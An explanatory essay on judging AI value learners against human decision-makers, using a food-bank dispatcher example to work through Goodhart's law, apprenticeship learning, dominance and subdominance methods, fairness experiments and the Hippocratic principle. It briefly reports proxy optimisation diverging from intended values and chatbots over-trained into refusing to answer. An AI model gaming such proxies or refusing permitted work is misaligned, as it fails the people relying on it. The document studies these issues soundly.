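# Judging Value Learners Against Human Decision-Makers

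## What does it mean to judge a value learner against humans instead of an ideal?

A value learner is an AI system that infers what people value from their behaviour, judgments or feedback and acts on the result. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people would want, took up the idea because small errors in a hand-written statement of human values can cause a machine to make serious mistakes, and learning the values from data looked more promising. One way to judge such a system is the matching standard, under which it succeeds to the degree that it recovers the true human values. Another is the comparative standard, under which it succeeds if it does at least as well as a named, realistic alternative, such as the people who would otherwise decide. The comparative standard has no canonical statement, but versions of it appear in alignment writing, machine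 learning, machine ethics and political philosophy.

Suppose a food bank passes donated food to forty pantries, shelters and school kitchens. Every afternoon a dispatcher decides which crates go where. She weighs hunger, distance, shelf life and who got nothing last week, but she could not put numbers on any of it. The food bank then buys a value learner, which takes in two years of her dispatch records, asks staff and recipients to choose between pairs of possible deliveries, and fits a scoring rule to their answers. It then sends the crates wherever the score is highest. The board wants to know whether to keep it.

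### The matching standard and its missing target

*What is ambitious value learning?* (Rohin Shah, 2018) describes a demanding form of the matching standard. In ambitious value learning, the system uses human behaviour to learn an explicit utility function, a rule that gives every possible course of events a number. It then picks the actions with the highest expected number. Shah offered this only as an answer to the problem of defining the behaviour people would want, so he assumed unlimited computing power and data. The data could even come from placing a person in a simulated world with false memories and watching what they do.

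Shah already treats human performance as a level to exceed, noting that work aimed at imitation can at best bring a machine up to that level, whereas a machine that maximises what humans care about could do better. At the food bank, an imitator will copy the dispatcher's habit of sending extra crates to the pantry whose manager phones most often. A system that has learned what she cares about should drop the habit, provided it is a mistake. In the discussion under the post, Shah says that a learner needs a good model of human mistakes before it can do better than humans. The dispatch records don't supply one. The extra crates may be a lapse, or they may be loyalty to a partner who has always turned up. The records fit both explanations, but the right deliveries depend on which is true.

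More data would help only if there were a fact for the data to reveal. Values are constructed when eliciting and reconciling them partly creates them, so that no prior fact determines the right answer. The alignment writer Charlie Steiner argues for something close to this in *Humans aren't agents*, using the example of a thermostat. A thermostat turns on the furnace when the house is cold, and one can predict its behaviour quite well by assuming it wants the house warm. But if the vents to the upper floor are blocked, it does nothing to unblock them, and behaves as if it wanted only the ground floor warm. Steiner treats each description as a model that predicts well in some surroundings, and denies that either captures what the thermostat really wants. He thinks people are like this too. In ancestral surroundings he would act like someone who wants fresh fruit, in modern ones like someone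 who wants Doritos, and with heroin in his brain like someone who wants more heroin. A less idealised model covers each new case, but no particular level of idealisation gives his true values.

One commenter objects that people, unlike thermostats, can introspect on their desires. Steiner answers that introspection is good at producing talk and much worse at producing a utility function over states of the universe. That seems right, but the thermostat example alone shows only that behaviour underdetermines values, and a person's considered judgment might still determine them. Participants in the discussion under Shah's post argue that this judgment may depend on the order in which people meet ideas. Somebody who hears convincing moral argument A and never hears B may end up with different life goals from somebody who hears B and never A. One participant hopes that his own conclusions would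 cluster around the same things in any order. If he is right, a value learner still has a target, though an imprecise one, at least for people like him. The problem is worse for a group. The food bank's staff may weigh hunger against waste differently depending on which they discussed first, and a vote may give different weights than a conversation would.

One answer in defense of the matching standard, also from that discussion, is to rank all possible sequences of action, take the best, and call any function that makes it optimal the true utility function. Such a function exists as long as the ranking does. Another participant replies that the definition now depends entirely on what "best" means, and that people will always worry about error by a standard they cannot properly describe. The definition does establish that there is a target, but it gives the food bank's board nothing to compare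 the learner's output with, and the board needs a verdict it can reach. Shah himself told readers that he would go on to argue that ambitious value learning is probably the wrong thing to aim for.

### What Armstrong and Steiner count as success

Two writers have tried to design value learning without assuming a fixed target, but neither measures it against people.

The Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (September 2019) introduced Armstrong's research agenda, which leaves most of the inference to the AI while people supply the assumptions and the method for combining what it finds. The AI identifies partial preferences, such as wanting to be rich rather than poor when the person imagines everything else staying the same, and these are combined into a utility function for one person at one time. Armstrong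 says he is constructing this function rather than discovering it, and he wants it to be adequate. It should respect the partial preferences, weighted by their strength, and avoid disasters however the builder settles the many arbitrary choices involved. He doesn't require the function to lead to better decisions than the person's own, and a selfish person's function will be selfish.

Steiner's own criteria come at the end of a series of posts on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to diverge from what it stood for once someone optimises it hard. The usual version compares a machine's proxy with people's "True Values". *Goodhart: Endgame* drops the True Values and compares only one set of inferred values with another. Steiner looks for schemes that stay sensitive to the broad range of human values, let people express preferences about how a machine should model them, avoid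 pushing the world into conditions unlike those the system learned from, and do nothing obviously bad. A learner that meets these conditions ends up somewhere in what he calls the "fuzzy blob" of values that one could reasonably ascribe to people. He uses humans as a standard only once, when he says that an AI that imitated human reasoning, only faster and for longer, would be better than humans at avoiding most obviously bad things, though he adds that this is not high praise.

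A commenter under *Humans aren't agents* gives the plainest comparative standard in this literature. In a one-sentence aside, the commenter says the main thing is to do much better than the default, in which well-meaning humans keep acting with the brains they have and without help from advanced AI. If people get by with fallible ideas of what they want, a machine's fallible idea of what they want need not be fatal. The commenters then turned to how to model humans and did not develop the suggestion.

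### Five things to fix

That sentence names an alternative and requires a large margin over it, but doesn't specify which decisions count or who scores them. No one can reach a verdict using a comparative standard until someone has specified its five parts. The food bank might specify them as follows.

| Part | What it fixes | At the food bank |
|---|---|---|
| Comparator | The person, institution or course of events on the other side | The dispatcher working alone with her phone and spreadsheet |
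| Domain | The decisions that the comparison covers | Ordinary weekday donations, excluding disaster relief and the admission of new pantries |
| Measure | How to score a decision | The share of food that spoils, and the votes of staff and recipients who see two plans without knowing whose they are |
| Margin | How much better the learner must be, or how much worse it may be, and still pass | No more spoilage than the dispatcher, and at least 55% of the votes |
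| Floors | Absolute limits that no favourable comparison can offset | No expired infant formula leaves the warehouse, and no pantry waits more than three weeks |

Suppose 12% of the food spoils under the dispatcher and 9% under the learner. The learner passes on that measure. With the same 9%, it would fail if compared with the food bank in the next county, which has refrigerated vans and loses 7%. An allocation with perfect foresight might lose 4%, five points less than the learner. Knowing that gap is useful if the board wants to find room for improvement, but not much help if it must choose between the learner and the dispatcher.

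The other parts matter just as much. A learner can cut spoilage by sending everything to the pantry next door, so the board also counts votes. A good weekday record is weak evidence of how the learner will do in the week after a flood. The learner fails if expired formula goes out even once, whatever its average. People often complain that humans set a low bar, but this is largely an objection to the choice of comparator and margin, and a board that agrees can change both.

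### Ranking without a picture of the best

Political philosophers have had a similar dispute about justice. John Rawls held that a theory of justice should begin with the principles of a perfectly just society, in which everyone complies and conditions are favourable, and only then turn to the actual world. Philosophers call this ideal theory. *Measuring justice in machine learning* (2020) explains that finding principles that work under ideal conditions better equips theorists to find principles for non-ideal ones.

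Amartya Sen rejected that order of work, arguing that people can see that one arrangement is less unjust than another, and act on it, without agreeing on what a perfectly just one would look like. Similarly, nobody needs to know that Everest is higher than two other mountains to compare the heights of those two. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020) draw on Sen in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, where they describe non-ideal theory as a kind of troubleshooting that begins from injustices people actually complain of. In 1969, the economist Harold Demsetz made a related complaint about his own profession. He wrote that economists compared existing institutions with an ideal norm, found them wanting, and recommended a change without asking whether any real alternative would do better. He called this the nirvana approach. A board that dismisses the learner because it falls short of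 perfect allocation, and goes back to losing 12% of its food, makes the same mistake.

There is also a more technical argument that the ideal is unnecessary, which Cameron Pattison (2025) sets out as the redundancy objection in *The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment*. Anyone who chooses an ideal must choose from several candidates, presumably by asking which best realises certain basic values. But those values can then rank the actual options directly, so the ideal adds nothing.

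Sen's redundancy argument only partly works for value learners, because it assumes that people already have basic values, and they lack these when values are constructed. The board does not need a picture of the perfect allocation, but it still has to choose a measure, and two reasonable measures may rank the learner and the dispatcher in opposite orders. Sen accepted that some pairs of options would stay unranked. A cautious board could claim an improvement only where every measure still under consideration agrees on it, a condition known as dominance.

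### Second best, and the wrong mountain

Under the matching standard, a learner succeeds "to the degree that" it recovers the true values, so a learner that comes closer should be better. A result from economics casts doubt on that inference, even where the true values exist. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 that when one condition of an optimum cannot be met, meeting the others may make matters worse. The philosopher David Estlund calls the corresponding error in political thought the fallacy of approximation.

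The food bank could face this problem with two pantries whose true needs are 60 and 40. In the ideal system, both report honestly and each gets food in proportion to its report, so they receive 60% and 40%. If the second pantry exaggerates and reports 90, and the learner still divides food in proportion to the reports, the first pantry gets 60 parts in 150, or 40%, which is 20 points too little. A crude even split would have missed by only 10 points, so keeping the ideal's proportional rule does harm here once the reports are no longer honest.

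Pattison finds the same pattern in earlier work on fair machine learning. In a just world nobody's race would matter to a lender or an employer, so designers tried removing race from the data. But postcodes, names and other features still indicated race, and removing the race column made the unfairness harder for developers to detect. Goodhart's law raises a further worry, specific to value learners. Steiner recounts the standard argument that even a proxy very close to the true values may stop matching them once a capable system optimises it, because optimisation leads to the states where the two differ.

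Comparing whole outcomes avoids the second-best problem because it never uses distance from an ideal, but comparing on a single dimension does not avoid it. If the board measured only how closely deliveries follow reported need, the learner would beat the even split and the first pantry would run short of food. The measure therefore has to cover enough of the situation to include any loss that a gain on one dimension causes on another.

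The other objection is to Sen's view, and A. John Simmons made it using Sen's own mountain analogy. Gerald Gaus later developed the analogy into a rugged landscape with many peaks. Somebody who always walks uphill will reach a peak, but it may well be a foothill, and they may have to come down again to reach the highest one. Jacob Barrett, whom Pattison quotes at length, names two ways this can happen. In combinatorial complexity, two changes are each good alone but bad together. For example, a food bank could save money by closing the cold store in its remotest district and delivering there daily, or it could cut spoilage by always sending fresh food to the nearest pantry. If it does both, the remote district gets no fresh food. In transitional complexity, two changes are good together, but making one sets back the other. If the learner takes over all the dispatching and the volunteers gradually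 leave, a later plan for volunteer-run kitchens may no longer be feasible.

Pattison replies that the ideal is likely to shift as AI systems change the society around them, so a fixed target would mislead and a moving one would not work as a long-term guide. He adds that agreement about justice in the abstract tends to disappear once people discuss policies. He prefers to picture injustice as a deep pit with many ways out, where almost any upward step is progress. This picture suits a system that still produces gross harms. It is less useful once a learner is roughly as good as a competent dispatcher, because the easy improvements have run out by then, and that is the level at which a comparison with humans becomes interesting.

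The objection does not seem refuted, since Barrett's two dynamics are real and passing a comparison today supports only one step, not the whole route. But the critics still need to explain how anyone could identify the ideal from here, and Gaus himself stresses that people understand arrangements close to their own much better than distant ones. Fazelpour and Lipton describe a more modest role for ideals, as hypotheses about what might solve a known problem, open to correction by the results. A food bank could treat a learned scoring rule this way and drop it if deliveries get worse.

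### Does alignment practice already work this way?

Pattison thinks that engineers have largely settled the matter in practice. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that developers used to make chatbots such as ChatGPT helpful and less harmful. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those marks, and then adjust the chatbot so that its responses get higher predicted scores. No one describes a perfectly just chatbot at any point. Developers fix failures as they appear, publish policies that mostly list harms to avoid, and expect to revise all of it. Even the AI company Anthropic, which used written principles in its "constitutional" method, described its original sixteen as an ad hoc selection.

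Pattison doubts that the reward model contains an ideal, for two reasons. Chatbots that go through too much of this training stop answering at all, as one would expect if they had learned to avoid harm but not to pursue any positive goal. Their moral answers also vary with the language of the prompt, which fits a patchwork of habits better than a consistent principle. His picture of the engineers differs from the picture of scholars in *Ideal theory in AI ethics* (2020), but they can both be true. That paper faults the scholars for being content with the limited analysis that ideal theory provides.

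The argument establishes less about human comparators than it may seem to. This kind of training compares two outputs of a machine, with a human as the judge. A chatbot could improve in every round and still decide worse than the person it replaces, because the training never compares it with that person. Pattison concedes that training still relies on the reward model's signal, but answers that nobody built the model by theorising about justice. That is a fair point about the model's origin, but Goodhart's law still applies, because a score that a system optimises hard can diverge from what people wanted whether philosophers or annotators supplied it. The success he cites is mainly that language models have become better at resisting toxic speech, and he himself calls the early models a low bar.

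Local judgments of better and worse are still useful to the food bank. Developers have used them to improve systems for years, so the lack of an agreed ideal is no reason to give up on assessment. Pattison expects ideals to regain some relevance in long-term planning, in positive duties as opposed to prohibitions, and in alignment across cultures. The first two already arise at the food bank, where a choice made this year can rule out a better one later and feeding people is a positive duty.

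## How can one decision-maker be better than another when the true values are unknown?

People can sometimes rank two decision-makers without knowing how much each part of a decision matters. If the learner's deliveries arrive sooner, spoil less and reach hungrier people than the dispatcher's, the board can rank the learner higher without settling whether speed matters more than waste. This is called dominance. It requires the learner to do at least as well as its comparator under every admissible value function, meaning every way of scoring outcomes that remains open because nothing shows which one is right.

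The set is usually large. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) note that many different reward functions, or rules for scoring what happens, often explain the same human demonstrations. Their imitation method hedges against this uncertainty instead of trying to identify the demonstrator's own function. Dominance is stricter than a hedge because it permits no loss under any function in the set, but it works whether or not one of those functions is the true one. If the food bank's staff construct their weights in a meeting next month, a learner that dominates today will not do worse under the weights they choose, as long as those weights were in the set.

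### Matching an expert without learning her values

The mathematics comes from apprenticeship learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task by watching an expert. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, begin with highway driving. A driver trades off speed, following distance, choice of lane, distance from pedestrians and much else. Abbeel and Ng say they can drive competently but could not confidently write down these trade-offs. They therefore assume that the reward in any situation is a weighted sum of features, numbers that describe the situation, such as whether the car has just hit another. The designer knows the features but not the weights.

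Under that assumption, the value of a policy, the rule that determines what an agent does in each situation, depends only on a short list of numbers. Each number is the total amount of one feature that the policy will collect on average over time, counting later moments slightly less. Abbeel and Ng call this list the policy's feature expectations, or μ. If w is the list of weights, the policy's value is w·μ, the sum of each entry multiplied by its weight. Two policies with the same μ have the same value whatever the weights are, so a learner that reproduces the expert's μ performs as well as the expert by the expert's own values, without anyone having to find out what those values are.

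The algorithm finds such a policy by repeatedly guessing the weights. It starts with an arbitrary policy and looks for the weights under which the expert beats it by the widest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds that policy to its collection, and looks for weights under which the expert beats every policy collected so far. It repeats these steps until no weights give the expert a lead larger than ε, a small tolerance the designer picks. Some random mixture of the collected policies then comes within ε of the expert's value for any weights whose absolute values add up to at most one. The weights it guessed may be quite different from the true ones.

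A designer who dislikes the mixture can inspect the collected policies and choose one. Abbeel and Ng show that, with k features, the designer needs to inspect at most k + 1 of them. A dispatching rule with three features would require inspecting at most four plans, and the board might agree on a plan more easily than on a set of weights.

### Maximising the worst-case gain

Matching limits how far the learner's performance can fall below or rise above the expert's. Syed and Schapire point out in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007) that such a learner will perform about as well as the expert, even if the expert performs badly. For example, a system that matches the dispatcher's averages will waste food if she does.

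Their remedy requires one more piece of information, the sign of each feature. The designer has to state every feature so that more of it is better when everything else stays equal, for example by counting the absence of collisions. The weights are then zero or positive, and one can scale them to add up to one. All such weightings together are the admissible value functions. Syed and Schapire look for the policy that achieves

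v* = max over policies π, min over weights w, of [ w·μ(π) − w·μ(expert) ]

One can read the formula as a game. A player picks a policy, and an opponent who has seen it picks the weights that make the policy do worst compared with the expert. The number v* is the largest gain over the expert that the player can guarantee.

v* cannot be negative. John von Neumann's minmax theorem implies that in a game of this kind, where the player may choose at random among policies, the result is the same if the opponent has to commit to the weights before the player moves. Knowing the weights, the player can choose the best possible policy for them, which is at least as good as the expert's. The gain is therefore zero or more for every set of weights the opponent could choose, including the most damaging one.

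The opponent does the most harm by putting all the weight on the feature where the policy gains least, so v* is the smallest gain on any feature, made as large as possible. If v* is positive, the learner dominates the expert by at least that margin. A v* of 0.1, for example, means the learner does at least 0.1 better on every feature, and so under every admissible weighting. If v* is zero, the best policy still at least matches the expert on every feature and may do better on some, but no policy beats the expert on all of them.

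The algorithm starts by giving all features equal weight and computing the best policy for those weights. It then moves weight towards the features on which that policy did poorly compared with the expert, computes the best policy again, and repeats. It outputs a random mixture of the policies from all the rounds. With enough demonstrations, the mixture's value is very probably at least the expert's value plus v*, minus a small error. The learner draws one policy at the start and keeps to it, so the guarantee applies to the average over draws. At least one policy in the mixture would meet the guarantee on its own, but which one depends on the unknown true weights.

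Syed and Schapire tested the method in a simulator where a car drives through random traffic on a three-lane highway. The features were speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert drove as fast as possible and did not care about collisions, and another drove slowly while trying to hit cars and leave the road.

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
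|---|---|---|---|
| "Fast" expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Learner that matches the fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Learner that maximises the worst-case gain | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| "Bad" expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Learner that matches the bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Learner that maximises the worst-case gain | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| The same method with no expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

Nobody can beat the fast expert on speed, so v* is zero in that test. The learner still more than halved the collisions without slowing down, which is an improvement under any weighting that counts collisions at all. With the bad expert, the learner ended up driving as it did with no expert, so the demonstrations seem to have taught it nothing useful. It drove well because the designers had specified that speed is good and that collisions and leaving the road are bad.

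All of this also assumes that the designer can predict the features of a policy that nobody has tried. This is easy in a simulator, but a food bank would have to estimate how much food would have spoiled on a route that no van has driven. Syed and Schapire sketch a cautious solution for such cases, in which the system learns the effects of actions from the expert's records and treats every rarely observed action as if it led to a dead end. This makes the guarantee safer but keeps the learner close to what the expert has already tried. In any case, the guarantee is relative to the designer's model of the world, which may differ from the user's beliefs.

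### Who decides the signs?

A driver who aims at other cars would be good at a demolition derby, and the recordings of the bad expert don't rule out that this was the task. A learner that had the signs wrong would depart from a good expert as confidently as a learner that had them right would depart from a bad one.

When the designer does not know a feature's sign, Syed and Schapire recommend entering the feature twice, once as it is and once negated. If every feature is entered this way, any gain over the expert on a feature is an equal loss on its negation, and the opponent can put all the weight on the loss. The learner can then avoid losing only by going back to mimicking the expert exactly, which makes v* zero.

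One such feature is the dispatcher's habit of sending extra crates to the pantry that phones most often. If the board cannot tell whether this habit is a lapse or a sign of loyalty, it has to include both possibilities, and the learner will keep the habit. The learner could still cut spoilage elsewhere, but v* is now zero whether or not it does, so the board would need another rule to choose among tied policies.

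Dominance therefore does not separate values from mistakes, but it does make the problem smaller. The board only has to say whether more of each feature is better, not how much the feature matters. People can often answer that about spoiled food or late deliveries even when they could not assign weights to them. But moral disputes are sometimes about whether more of a feature is better or worse, and in those cases the method can rely only on the expert's own behaviour.

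### A comparison with two features, and then a third

Suppose the board agrees on two features, fairness and speed, and scores each from 0 to 1, where higher is better. It has two candidate systems.

| | Fairness | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Learner A | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Learner B | 0.9 | 0.5 |

If fairness has weight w and speed has weight 1 − w, learner A's lead over the dispatcher is 0.1w + 0.1(1 − w). This equals 0.1 for every w, so learner A dominates the dispatcher. Learner B's lead is 0.4w − 0.1(1 − w), or 0.5w − 0.1. Learner B does not dominate the dispatcher, because this lead is negative when w is below 0.2, zero at 0.2, and positive above it.

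B may still be the better system, because it scores higher than A when fairness has more than two fifths of the weight. With equal weights, the dispatcher scores 0.55, A scores 0.65 and B scores 0.70. A board that insists on dominance over the dispatcher may therefore give up a larger improvement to avoid the risk of a loss. It can reduce this problem by agreeing on a range of weights. If every member thinks that fairness deserves at least a quarter of the weight, the board can rule out the weightings under which B scores below the dispatcher, and B then dominates the dispatcher too. The members can still disagree about the weights within that range.

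The size of A's lead is less reliable than its direction because the size depends on the scale used for each feature. If the board measured speed in hours saved instead of on a scale from 0 to 1, A would still be ahead on both features, but its smallest gain would be a different number. The board therefore has to agree on the scales before it uses v* as its margin.

Suppose the board forgot a third feature, the chance for pantries to appeal against a delivery. The dispatcher answers her own phone and usually listens to appeals, so she scores 0.8 on this feature. Learner A fixes the day's plan at three o'clock and rarely changes it, so it scores 0.2. If appeals have weight u and the other two features share the rest, A's lead becomes 0.1(1 − u) − 0.6u, or 0.1 − 0.7u. The dispatcher is better once u exceeds one seventh, about 14%. If appeals have half the weight, A trails her by 0.25.

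A won under every possible weighting of the original two features, fairness and speed. More data on those features would have made the board more confident in that result without ever revealing the problem. The omission may also be connected to A's speed, since A may be fast partly because it doesn't stop to hear appeals. This is another example of Goodhart's law, here applied to the choice of features.

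Abbeel and Ng give a partial answer. If the true reward contains something that the features cannot express, their learner falls behind the expert by at most an amount proportional to the size of the omission. In Syed and Schapire's version, the omission lowers the learner's performance by at most about twice its largest value at each step. This limit is reassuring when the omission is known to be small. A board that has forgotten appeals does not know how large the omission is, and for a pantry that receives the wrong food every week, the omission may be larger than anything on the list.

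A longer list of features makes it harder to overlook a loss, but it leaves most pairs of decision-makers unranked. If two people are equally good overall and each feature is an independent coin toss between them, the chance that one beats the other on every feature is 1 in 2 with two features, 1 in 32 with six, and 1 in 512 with ten. Real features tend to be correlated, so the actual chances may be much higher, but adding a feature can never rank a pair in which neither person already beat the other on everything.

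### How far is a learner from dominating?

The dispatcher's deputy and weekend volunteers also make plans, and some of them are much better at it than others. A learner that beats their average may still be worse than the best of them. *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization* (Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) therefore aims to dominate every human demonstration. It describes behaviour by its costs, so lower numbers are better. If the learner is no worse than a demonstration on any cost, it is at least as good for that demonstrator, whatever non-negative weights she gives the costs.

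The weights may even differ between demonstrations, so the method can handle constructed values, such as those of a dispatcher who worries about waste on Monday and hunger on Tuesday. Ziebart and colleagues also avoid modeling human mistakes, which they consider harder than imitation. They cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that no general method can choose the right model of human error without strong assumptions.

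They call a system γ-superhuman if it dominates a randomly drawn human demonstration with probability of at least γ. A γ of 1 is usually out of reach, because one person is excellent on one cost, another is excellent on a different one, and no single behaviour beats them both. Subdominance measures how far the learner falls short. For cost number k it is

max(0, α_k × (learner's cost k − human's cost k) + 1)

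The total is either the sum over the costs or the largest single term. The number α_k sets how steeply the term rises with a shortfall. The added 1 means the term reaches zero only when the learner beats the human by at least 1/α_k, which gives some protection when new demonstrations are slightly better than the old ones. Training adjusts the learner's behaviour to minimise the average subdominance over all the demonstrations, and fits the α values at the same time.

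The two learners at the food bank illustrate the formula. Subtracting each score from 1 turns it into a cost, so for fairness and speed the dispatcher has costs of 0.5 and 0.4, A has 0.4 and 0.3, and B has 0.1 and 0.5. With both α values set to 10, the margin is 0.1. A beats the dispatcher by exactly the margin on both costs, so its subdominance is 0. B's subdominance is 0 on fairness and 10 × 0.1 + 1 = 2 on speed. An exact copy of the dispatcher would have 1 on each cost, which also totals 2. B's large lead on fairness does not offset its worse speed, because that would require knowing how much speed a gain in fairness is worth, and nobody has specified this.

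The α values do reintroduce some exchange rate, however, because they determine how heavily training weights each shortfall. Ziebart and colleagues prove that, without the added margin, the summed subdominance equals the most the learner could lose to the human under any weights between zero and α. When full dominance is impossible, minimising summed subdominance is therefore a way to keep the worst-case loss small. Syed and Schapire's method also does this, but it measures the loss against the average of the demonstrations instead of against each one separately.

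Once the learner beats a demonstration by the margin on every cost, that demonstration no longer affects the training. Poor demonstrations therefore drop out without anyone having to go through the records and label the careless volunteers. The share of demonstrations that still affect the training at the end also gives an estimate of performance. If 10 of 50 remain, the learner will on average dominate at least 80% of new demonstrations, provided that the new ones come from the same population.

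Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on people moving a computer cursor. Twenty participants each had to reach a circle at least 200 pixels away in 300 separate tasks. Six costs described the cursor's position, velocity and acceleration along and across the direct path. The researchers compared the method with maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method that infers a cost function under which the observed movements are likely and treats departures from it as noise.

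On tasks withheld from training, the new method dominated 78% of the human movements, and the standard method dominated 50%. Removing the slowest movements from the training data raised the standard method to 72%. At most 22% of people could be 78%-superhuman themselves because, as later work by the same group explains, someone near the bottom of that 22% could not dominate the others in it. The result is therefore strong for human-made data. But pointing at a circle involves hardly any dispute about values, and all six costs have obvious signs.

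### Fairness measures that conflict

Dominance is more useful where people disagree about trade-offs. *Superhuman Fairness* (Memarrast, Vu and Ziebart, 2023) applied subdominance to one of the best-known disagreements in machine learning, which is how to define fairness between groups. Several common definitions conflict, so no set of decisions can satisfy them all. Most methods require the designer to choose a compromise. Asking stakeholders for their preferences does not settle the choice, since somebody still has to decide whose preferences count for more.

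Memarrast and colleagues propose a more modest aim, which is to produce decisions that every stakeholder prefers to the human ones as often as possible. They use four costs:

- the rate of wrong predictions
- the gap between groups in how often they receive a positive decision (demographic parity)
- the gap in how often people with the same true outcome receive it (equalised odds)
- the gap in how often the decisions turn out to be right (predictive rate parity)

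Any stakeholder whose dissatisfaction never falls when one of these costs rises will prefer a γ-superhuman classifier to the human decisions at least a fraction γ of the time. Stakeholders can combine the costs in different ways, and the combination need not be a weighted sum.

The experiments used two standard datasets. In Adult, with 45,222 records, the task is to predict whether a household earns more than $50,000 a year, and the groups are men and women. In COMPAS, with 6,172 records, the task is to predict reoffending, and the groups are racial. The table gives the share of reference decisions that each method beat on all four costs. In the noisy versions, the experimenters randomly flipped 20% of the outcome labels and group memberships before producing the reference decisions.

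| Method | Adult | Adult, noisy | COMPAS | COMPAS, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimising subdominance | 96% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Optimising several fairness measures together | 42% | 0% | 18% | 18% |
| Correcting decisions for demographic parity | 16% | 86% | 100% | 80% |
| Correcting decisions for equalised odds | 0% | 66% | 100% | 88% |

The experiments involved no human decision-makers, so these numbers are not evidence that the classifier beats people. The reference decisions came from existing fairness algorithms, which the experimenters ran 50 times on random parts of the data. On the clean COMPAS data, two of the older methods also beat every reference decision, so the reference decisions there were a weak standard. The table does support the claim that aiming at dominance produces it far more reliably than aiming at one chosen compromise. Two other methods in the test, which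 each enforced one kind of fairness strictly, never beat a reference decision on all four costs at once. They did very well on some costs but were less accurate as a result.

Memarrast and colleagues acknowledge the problem of the missing feature. Their classifier ignores any idea of fairness outside its list, such as a right of appeal. They add that the method assumes the human decisions are well-intentioned but somewhat noisy. If the people in the comparison were thoroughly unfair, a system could beat them on every cost and still be unfair. If someone can specify the right trade-off from first principles or elicit it reliably, optimising for it should give better results than aiming for dominance.

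### Acceptable instead of optimal

Most imitation methods assume that the demonstrator tried to act optimally and nearly succeeded. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption and instead uses the economist Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, that people facing a hard decision look for an option that is good enough. Each demonstrator has an aspiration level, a cost that she wants to stay below. This level may change as she gains experience or gets tired, and the learner never finds out what it is.

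If the dispatcher's plan was acceptable to her, its cost was below her threshold. A plan with zero subdominance is no worse than hers on any of the listed costs, so its total cost is no higher and must also be below the threshold. Shah and colleagues prove this for every cost function that adds up the listed costs with non-negative weights, even after stretching their scales. They then use subdominance directly as the training signal. Ziebart and colleagues had instead used it to learn a cost function and then found the best behaviour for that function, a step that Shah and colleagues regard as a bottleneck.

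The first experiments used five simulated control tasks, with demonstrations from a mediocre artificial policy. The measure was a ratio, where 1 means the learner dominates demonstrations as often as a randomly chosen demonstration dominates the others. On lunar lander, a game about landing a spacecraft gently, the basic version of the method scored 1.03, and none of the existing methods exceeded 0.02. On hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, an existing method called GAIL did better, scoring 6.40 against 1.63.

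A system can do well on a single score and still fail to dominate, as the existing method T-REX did. In the cart-pole task, where a cart must balance a pole, it scored 199 points, compared with 200 for the best method. But T-REX's ratio was only 0.04, because it kept the pole upright by moving the cart sideways much more than the demonstrations did. A demonstrator who cared about a steady cart might have found that unacceptable.

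In other cases, a method had a high ratio but scored worse than the demonstrations. A version of the new method that learned its own features from preferences had the highest ratio on lunar lander, 2.24, but it averaged −269 points in the game, while the demonstrations averaged 113. GAIL also had a high ratio on hopper but scored 601 points, against 858 for the demonstrations. A method can dominate more demonstrations than usual and still do terribly against the rest, and an average can hide kinds of failure that no demonstrator would produce. The game's score may also reward something that the listed features leave out, as the board's list left out appeals.

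Shah and colleagues also collected lunar lander demonstrations from non-expert players using a game controller. The players averaged 173 points on the demonstrations kept for testing, and the basic version of the method averaged 193. Its four variants ranged from −487 to 6, and every existing method scored below zero. The 20-point lead is small compared with the standard deviation of the human attempts, which was 118, and a lead in points is a weaker result than dominance on every feature. Shah and colleagues leave tasks with no true score to check against, where people's idea of what is acceptable is subjective and changes over time, to future work.

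## Can a learner guarantee that it will not do worse than a person acting alone?

A learner that beat most of last year's plans can still make a disastrous one tomorrow. Before the food bank's board lets the learner take over dispatching, it may want a guarantee that covers future decisions. Researchers have developed such guarantees by comparing the learner with one person, either the user it helps or a mentor it can consult. These guarantees depend on assumptions about that person, and they are weak if that person makes bad decisions.

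### The Hippocratic principle

In March 2021, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed the Hippocratic principle. It requires an AI not to make things worse than if the user had handled them alone, on average and by the user's own beliefs. In symbols, for every T,

E over υ ~ ζ of ( E[V_υ(T) | user acts alone] − E[V_υ(T) | AI acts] )₊ ≤ δ

Here υ is a complete hypothesis about how the world works, what the user would do in it and what she values, and ζ is the probability the AI initially gives each hypothesis. T is any event that marks when to measure the outcome, and V_υ(T) is the value to the user of the situation at that moment. The subscript plus turns negative numbers into zero. For each hypothesis, we calculate how much worse things go with the AI than without it, counting any improvement as zero. The average of these losses must not exceed a small number δ.

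Because improvements count as zero, a gain under one hypothesis cannot offset a loss under another. Suppose the dispatcher habitually sends extra crates to the pantry that phones most, and the learner gives a 90% chance that this is a lapse and a 10% chance that it expresses loyalty. Dropping the habit would gain 5 points of value if it is a lapse and lose 2 if it is loyalty. A system that maximised expected value would drop it, for an average gain of 4.3. The Hippocratic test counts only the loss, which averages 0.2, and forbids the change if δ is 0.05. If the learner had put the chance of loyalty at 2%, the average loss would be 0.04 and the test would allow the change. Dominance would forbid it in both cases, however unlikely the loss.

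The inequality must hold for every T, so nobody can make a learner pass by choosing a convenient T. Kosoy describes this as a comparison, at any given moment, between keeping the AI on and turning it off.

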